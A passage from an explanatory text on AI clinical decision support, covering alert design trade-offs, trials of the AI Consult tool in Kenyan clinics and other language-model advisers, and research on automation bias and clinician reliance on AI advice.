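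A flag that reads only "not tested in this group" scores poorly under this rule. The statement is nearly always true, but for *p* an alert counts as right only if a better choice exists for the patient. Suppose the flag appears for 1,000 patients and only 50 of them could take an equally effective drug with reassuring data. Doctors switch 20% of these 50, and each switch has a 2% chance of averting serious harm, because most untested drugs would not have caused it. The benefit is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.2 units per flag.

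The table compares this design with two others, on the assumptions that a passive line has a total burden of 0.05 units but prompts half as many switches, and that naming the alternative doubles the number of switches.

| Design | Flags | Benefit per flag | Cost per flag | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert: "not tested in this group" | 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2,300 |
| Passive line with the same words | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +50 |
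| Interruptive alert that appears only if a better-studied drug exists, and offers it | 50 | 8 | 2.5 | +275 |

The numbers are made up, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed a lot, because the general alert interrupts doctors for 950 patients without offering a better option. The meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues also gives some support to the alert that offers another drug. In it, systems that let clinicians carry out the advice within the tool improved care by 4.4 points more than others. Like their figure for required reasons, this comes from comparing different trials.

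The calculation also leaves out the risk that a doctor who reads "not tested" will stop a treatment that has no substitute. If the passive line led doctors to do this for 5 of the 950 patients without an alternative, and each had a 5% chance of serious harm from the untreated illness, the loss would be 250 units, five times the line's net benefit. This is another reason for the flag to mention the danger of stopping treatment.

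In the running example, the alert offering a better-studied drug could appear only after somebody had recorded the woman's pregnancy. The doctor would have to ask her first, and a prompt to ask is also an interruption that has to pass the same test. It is more likely to pass than the warning "not tested in this group", because it gives the doctor a specific action and takes only a few seconds to answer.

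## Do AI advisers change care and patient outcomes?

Each alert in those trials looked for a problem that someone had defined in advance. A language model can comment on a whole visit, including mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, but its advice helps a patient only if four conditions hold. The advice must be better than what the clinician would have done anyway, the clinician must notice it, the clinician must change the decision, and the new decision must improve the patient's health. Recent trials of language-model advisers fell short on different conditions.

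Researchers have studied one of these tools, AI Consult, in tens of thousands of visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma, treat most patients there without a doctor to consult. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, describes a good result in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. His heart rate was available to her, but she had not acted on it. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because the rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect and started treatment.

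### From advice on request to a background check

Penda's first decision support was a set of decision trees for some common conditions, which it added to its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trees, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only a small part of clinical officers' work. In February 2024 Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback from a language model when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

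Physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026). Penda's own staff rated 99 cases from the early months and found nothing unsafe. If the true rate of harmful recommendations was 7.8% throughout, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably applied different standards.

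Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed visits. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first notes was completely gone from the final version, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in final notes. These counts don't show whether the tool did more good than harm, because a trivial risk counts the same as a deadly one.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask for advice. The new version works as follows:

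1. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.
2. The model's instructions contain Kenyan guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
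3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer can then change the plan or leave it alone. If the officer changes it, the model checks it again.

A red alert is therefore interruptive, but it is not a hard stop.

The designers adjusted what triggers each color of alert in AI Consult by editing its instructions and examples. They made missing vital signs a red alert, since an officer can't make a sound diagnosis without them. Missing details of the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the threshold. AI Consult can therefore warn about unrecorded information, though the designers' choices strongly influence which omissions it treats as serious.

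The timing of the check also mattered. Penda considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but in testing, officers had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back.

### The 2025 rollout

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

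| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a fall of 7.2 percentage points, and if that is 13% of the original rate, the original rate was about 55%. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), argues that unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit. The follow-up calls partly support this. Only about 4% of the patients who answered said they were not feeling better, so either most of the errors had little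 short-term effect or the raters were strict. The figure was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The raters also saw only what officers had written, and an alert about a missing blood pressure reading improves the note even if the patient gets the same treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for a more independent test.

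The rollout also shows how much the result depended on persuading officers to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the model's last check still found a serious problem. The software also ran silently for officers who could not see the alerts, so Penda could compare the two groups. In the first month, officers who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than officers who did not, which suggests that the advice changed few decisions.

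Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and sent each officer their own "left in red" rate and how it ranked against other officers' rates. The rate fell substantially, and the effect on errors grew. Officers could still ignore the advice, but their managers were now measuring how often they did. The measure also rewards officers for following the model's advice, whether or not it is right.

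Over the rollout, the share of visits with at least one initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and it may be, but officers could also have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts without changing much else.

### The randomized trial

Four days after the rollout comparison ended, a randomized trial sponsored by PATH, a global health nonprofit, began in the same network. PATH (2025) announced that the trial would examine whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients unnecessary repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported the results in June in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

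The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients, whom research assistants telephoned 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which officers had used the tool.

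Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a raw comparison partly measures the difference between clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

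| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for individual officers could also have contributed, because it reduces the influence of a few very busy officers whose results can dominate the raw totals.

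If this explanation is right, the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't show a benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. If the tool had no effect, about 13% of such trials would give an odds ratio at least this far from 1. The raw difference doesn't show harm either, because chance could easily produce a difference of 0.15 percentage points. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

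Some accounts make this result sound better than it is. There were more treatment failures with AI, but NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a statistical model's estimate of the change in odds. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

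The result is a little more uncertain because the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, a difference of 32 in a trial with 196 failures.

### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 rollout gave little reason to expect so much. Suppose that every failure came from a treatment error and that AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. By the formula used earlier for birth defects,

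$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.0187 \times 0.9813}{0.0026^2} \approx 43{,}000$$

patients in each group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and the trial's planners allowed for this by increasing the number by half. That brings the total to about 130,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

A trial could be smaller if it compared only visits that triggered a red alert, which signals a serious problem. AI Consult can run silently, so researchers could identify these visits even when the officer didn't see the alert. If red alerts occur in 40% of visits and account for the whole benefit, the effect is two and a half times as large in those visits as across all visits. The trial would then need about 52,000 visits instead of 130,000, assuming similar failure rates in visits with and without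 red alerts. It would have to randomly show or hide each alert, because officers who learn to avoid red alerts would otherwise have a different mix of red-alert visits from their colleagues.

The officers without AI may also have performed unusually well for a comparison group. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback. If the trial assigned officers without regard to the earlier rollout, about half of those without AI would have just spent up to 11 weeks using it. Anything they learned from it and retained would have made the two groups more alike. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the comparison officers access to the tool, which affected 45 visits.

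### Better notes but much the same treatment

The trial did find a difference in the notes. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with AI had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74), the completeness of the note (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). The University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a claim that matches these ratings.

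However, AI Consult let officers copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's writing. A well-written plan may still lead to better care if the officer carries it out, but the trial's more specific measures of care showed no clear improvement.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about antibiotics in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
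| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 17.4% | 23.5% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Diabetes test for patients at risk | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Young children referred to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

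Prescribing for fever is the most direct test, since unnecessary antibiotics are a common and well-understood error. Officers with AI prescribed an antibiotic to 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, compared with 79% for officers without it. Only 315 patients had a fever that high, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

In an analysis the researchers added after seeing the data, officers with AI spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, more than the $0.04 the language model cost. The saving could come from cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer. The comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

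### What officers did after a red alert

The panel's review of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts is the best evidence of where the benefit was lost. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

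Officers had to open every red alert, and they acted on at least part of the advice in more than three-quarters of cases, so inattention was not the main problem. Clinicians override ordinary drug alerts far more often than these officers refused advice. Most of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. They gave at least 484 of those responses, even if all 232 refusals were unjustified. An officer might, for example, order a recommended test but keep an antibiotic that the model had flagged.

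The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, unlike the later part of the 2025 rollout, so it comes closer to testing the software alone. The effect seems to have weakened mainly between clinicians reading the advice and changing their decisions, and any remaining effect on patients' health was too small for the trial to detect.

But the panel's standard may be too demanding. Its members worked from the record, while the officer saw the patient. In the 2025 rollout, patients paid cash for 44% of visits, so an officer may have skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't afford it, without recording the reason. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being useful. A suggestion to take a fuller history would suit almost any patient, so 91.8% is not the positive predictive value of the alerts. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the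 time and seldom wrong.

The panel judged 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians should not have followed all of it. None of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the trial appeared to be related to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Pregnant patients in the trial

The trial provides little evidence about advice in pregnancy. It excluded people who came for routine antenatal care or other planned visits, such as vaccinations. A pregnant woman with a fever could take part, but the paper doesn't report results for pregnant patients separately.

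The woman in the running example could therefore have been eligible if she had come to the clinic for her illness. Penda could instruct the model to treat a missing pregnancy status like missing vital signs and show a red alert before the officer prescribes a drug that might be harmful. The alert could prompt the officer to ask about an unrecorded pregnancy like hers. The red-alert review suggests most officers would respond at least partly. A partial response may be enough for a simple question about pregnancy, which an officer either asks or doesn't.

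### Certified software that did no better than ordinary searching

In another 2026 trial, ALLIANCE, a language-model tool did not help doctors diagnose more accurately. European regulators have cleared the tool, Prof. Valmed, for medical diagnosis. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the trial assigned 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries to diagnose difficult rheumatology cases with this tool or with conventional resources. The registration details on the website Syfrah show that the comparison group could use anything except language models.

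The physicians worked on written cases, so the trial could not measure any effect on patients. Each physician gave a diagnosis before and after looking for help. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional resources. Physicians therefore improved just as much with conventional resources as with the software. Without a comparison group, the improvement of 11 percentage points would have been attributed to the software.

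The software's low accuracy limited how much it could help. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, the same share that physicians diagnosed correctly with its help. Its three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 47.6% of cases. Physicians could therefore have done considerably better if they had always recognized the correct suggestion, but choosing between plausible rheumatic diseases is the difficult part of the task.

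The tool did save physicians time. They averaged 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without it, according to the news site RheumNow, which also notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. Saving almost two minutes per case could be valuable in a busy clinic, as long as physicians don't become less careful. The researchers were concerned that some participants relied on the tool too much.

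### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the tool

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, an adviser built from several language models. Doctors in one emergency unit could use SHAKED but had to open it themselves, while a parallel unit had no access. The trial included 1,138 patients across both units. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

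The advice was apparently good, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5) would open it for about 29% four hours later (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40).

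Yesil attributes the fall in use within shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures show only that use declined with time on shift. Doctors may also have had more patients later on, or have been finishing work on patients for whom they had already consulted the tool. The decline over the four weeks could partly reflect novelty wearing off. The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, so some may have learned where it was useful and sensibly ignored it elsewhere.

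Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultation time was 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but this could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.077). Length of stay is a poor test of medical advice because it depends heavily on free beds and test results, so better use of the tool might not have changed it.

AI Consult avoids this loss of attention by running its checks in the background, so a tired officer doesn't have to remember to open it. Penda still had trouble getting officers to change their decisions.

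COMPOSER, the sepsis model described earlier, had an easier task at nearly every step from alert to outcome. Its alerts all concerned one often fatal disease with a standard treatment, so even a modest improvement in care could produce a detectable fall in deaths. A general adviser like AI Consult comments on hundreds of problems, most of which get better within two weeks whatever the officer does.

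## Does leaving the final decision to the clinician catch the tool's errors?

In an advisory design, the clinician serves as a safeguard because she can ignore the tool when it is wrong. This works only if she can tell good advice from bad. She can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a clinician who ignored every recommendation would never be misled by the tool, but she would gain nothing from it.

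Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. To measure it, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, so many experiments use advice with deliberate errors.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They judged two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also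 saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when working alone. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models gave no explanations, the harm per case from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard model. At those rates, clinicians would be better off with no tool if more than about one case in five came with biased advice.

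The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80 (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, University of Michigan). But these explanations reduced the harm by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Explanations have helped little in other studies too. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with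 the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists used the standard BI-RADS scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81% and 25%, and for very experienced ones 82% and 46%.

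These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying them directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. A real tool might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled but might also make them less suspicious when an error did occur.

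Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. The software marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the software could still have affected the experienced readers somewhat.

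Language models cause the same problem, even for doctors trained to use them. In 2025, researchers tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians assessed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and that the group with flawed advice did significantly worse. Making the tool optional therefore did not prevent its errors from affecting the physicians' assessments.

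### How many errors does the final decision catch?

The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could then change their own.

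Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also let readers work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

Physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, about a third. In 17 cases they gave up a correct answer after seeing CORA's wrong one. In the other 44, their answers were wrong both before and after they saw CORA's.

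Those 44 cases show a weakness in relying on clinicians to catch a tool's errors, because the same questions tend to be hard for both people and models. The physicians' first answers were wrong for 48% of the questions CORA got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. A doctor who is right about 71% of the time overall may therefore be right only about half the time when the tool is wrong.

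*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a similar overlap in a trial of an AI tool for pathologists. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists agreed with its wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 their diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. In the other 12, they changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Counting all 93 as automation bias would greatly exaggerate how often the tool misled them, but the pathologists were still not a reliable check on it, since they agreed with most of its errors.

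Physicians changed their answers more often when they thought a source cited by CORA supported its answer, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% without it. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it.

The last comparison is small, and the physicians' opinions of the sources may not have caused their decisions. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. Still, a citation can easily give false reassurance. In the running example, a model could cite a well-run trial to support the new drug, and the doctor could confirm that the trial found what the model claimed. But if the trial had excluded pregnant women, it would not support giving the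 drug to this patient.

### When no flag appears

A tool can also mislead a doctor by displaying nothing. If it usually warns about drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, a prescription without a warning looks as if it has passed a check. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues use the term automation complacency for when a user wrongly assumes that the system is working properly and stops watching for failures. In an experiment that Lyell and colleagues published in 2017, medical students wrote prescriptions in simulated software. They missed more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no decision support.

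Clinicians can reasonably feel reassured when no flag appears if the tool is sensitive enough. In the hypothetical clinic where 20 of 1,000 women are pregnant, a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate leaves 884 women without a flag, 2 of whom are pregnant. An unflagged woman therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2% before the check. The weaker tool described earlier, which relies on folic acid prescriptions and notes about missed periods, leaves 943 women without a flag, 12 of whom are pregnant. The chance is then 1.3%, nearly six times as high, although the clinician sees the same screen with either tool when no flag appears.

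Suppose that without any tool, doctors ask a share $q_0$ of women about pregnancy. After the clinic installs a tool with sensitivity *s*, they ask every flagged woman and a share *q* of the others. If asking always reveals a pregnancy, the tool increases the number of pregnancies found only if

$$s+(1-s)\,q>q_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q>\frac{q_0-s}{1-s}$$

If doctors used to ask 60% of women and the tool's sensitivity is 40%, they must still ask more than a third of the unflagged women to find more pregnancies than before. If they ask only a quarter, they will find 11 of the 20 pregnancies, compared with 12 without the tool. With a sensitivity of 90%, the tool would help even if doctors stopped asking unflagged women. The danger is therefore greatest when a tool's sensitivity is low but doctors believe it is high.

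The woman with the unrecorded pregnancy gets no flag, so her doctor may think the software has checked for pregnancy and found none, when it has only found no pregnancy entry. The "not recorded" line suggested earlier would correct this misunderstanding.

### Rejecting good advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiologists' societies, describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. In the CORA study, physicians whose first answer was wrong rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 of 171 cases. But RheumNow reports that in the trial of Prof. Valmed, physicians seldom relied too little on the tool, and that their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

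Two trials of GPT-4 also compared physicians with the model working alone. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The same group's second trial, published in 2025, had 92 physicians decide how to manage patients, for example which tests or treatments to order. In a 2026 trial, Everett, Koshy and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a custom system that compared the clinician's assessment with the AI's and commented on where they disagreed. The table shows the results of all three trials alongside those for CORA.

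| Task | Effect of the tool on clinicians' scores | Clinicians with the tool compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (2024) | +2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) | The tool alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it |
| Management with GPT-4 (2025) | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) | No clear difference |
| Diagnosis with a collaborative system (2026) | Improved | No demonstrated advantage over the tool alone |
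| Dermatology questions with CORA (2026) | +11.8 points | About 5 points lower than the tool alone |

In the 2024 trial, physicians had access to a model that outperformed them but gained little from it. Some may have rejected its advice, and others may have asked it poor questions. The researchers wrote the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the physicians had to write their own, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure only aversion to the model's advice. In the management trial, physicians improved but took about two minutes longer per case, which would be a considerable delay in a busy clinic.

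A larger body of research also shows a small benefit from language models. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies that compared physicians with and without a model's help. The average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). An update with 42 studies, covering research up to June 2026, found an average improvement of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

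If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.22 means an average physician with a model would score higher than about 59% of physicians without one, instead of 50%. The benefit varied widely between models and medical fields, and most of the studies were preprints or simulations. The estimate doesn't show how much of the possible benefit the physicians missed, because it compares them only with other physicians and not with the model working alone.

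### Should clinicians lead less where the tool is better?

In the CORA study, physicians who made the final decision were 82.6% accurate. Accepting every CORA answer would have raised accuracy to 87.5%, and accepting only CORA's correct answers while keeping all of their own correct ones would have raised it to 94%. The physicians therefore knew some of the answers that CORA got wrong, but they could not reliably tell when to trust their own judgment over CORA's.

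Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (a difference of −0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

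The main argument for giving clinicians a smaller role where a tool clearly outperforms them is that their changes may introduce more errors than they remove. If so, requiring a doctor's approval makes care worse, even though it makes someone responsible for that care.

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 strengthens the argument because it used real emergency patients, not invented ones. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the health records available at three points, from triage to hospital admission. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall. In one case, a patient was getting worse and the medical team thought a drug for a blood clot wasn't working. The model correctly pointed to the patient's history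 of lupus as a possible cause.

However, the model and the physicians in such comparisons work from the same facts. An emergency doctor can normally ask a patient about her last period or notice that she is short of breath, but a written case removes this advantage. The model also relied on the work of clinicians who had examined and questioned the Boston patients and written down what they learned. The researchers note that the model used only text, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. One of them, Adam Rodman, doubts that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

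An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a tool is right in 90% of cases when the record is complete, but in 50% when a decisive fact is missing. A doctor is right in 80% of both kinds of case because she can find the missing fact. If *m* is the share of cases with a missing fact, the tool's accuracy is

$$0.9(1-m)+0.5m=0.9-0.4m$$

In a test with only complete records, the tool would be 10 points more accurate than the doctor. In a clinic where 40% of records lack a decisive fact, the doctor would be 6 points more accurate. They would be equally accurate if 25% of records lacked one. Before giving a tool more authority, a hospital would therefore need to know how often its records lack such facts, which a test on complete records can't measure.

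This reply is also limited, because doctors often see broken-leg exceptions that aren't real. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged most responses to red alerts unjustified, even though the officers could examine their patients. The reply is also a stronger argument for having clinicians gather the facts than for having them make every final decision. A doctor could ask the missing question and enter the answer, and the tool might then choose better than she would.

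That isn't enough for the woman in the running example, because the model has no training data on pregnant patients. There might be a better case for giving more authority to a tool that screens standard X-rays, because the image contains most of what the task requires and researchers can check the tool's answers.

### Telling clinicians that the tool is unsure

If clinicians can't recognize the tool's errors, the tool could show them how uncertain each answer is. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed papers on 130 such systems that were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were publicly available. Most commonly, the systems displayed a plain probability such as "risk = 70%", as 68 of them did. Very few showed how uncertain that probability was.

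A plain probability can be hard to interpret. Gray and colleagues give the example of a sleep apnea tool that displays "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of her time asleep. Even if the meaning is clear, a doctor should treat an estimate of 31% with a range of 29% to 33% very differently from one with a range of 5% to 95%, which is almost useless. If the tool doesn't show the range, the doctor can't tell the two apart.

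Only one of the 130 papers tested whether an explicit "unsure" output affected decisions, by checking whether the label reduced missed cases. That can show whether the model gives the label to the right patients, but not whether clinicians make better decisions when they see it. The review therefore offers no evidence that an "outside training data" notice helps clinicians judge when to rely on the tool.

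Other research gives some reason to doubt that clinicians will catch the tool's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes evidence that clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even when told that the system was unreliable. A general warning like this is easy to ignore because it applies equally to right and wrong advice. A warning about a particular patient would be more useful if it appeared mainly when the advice was wrong.

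Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. This could help with borderline mammograms, but it would make errors more convincing when a model gives a high probability for a patient unlike those in its training data.

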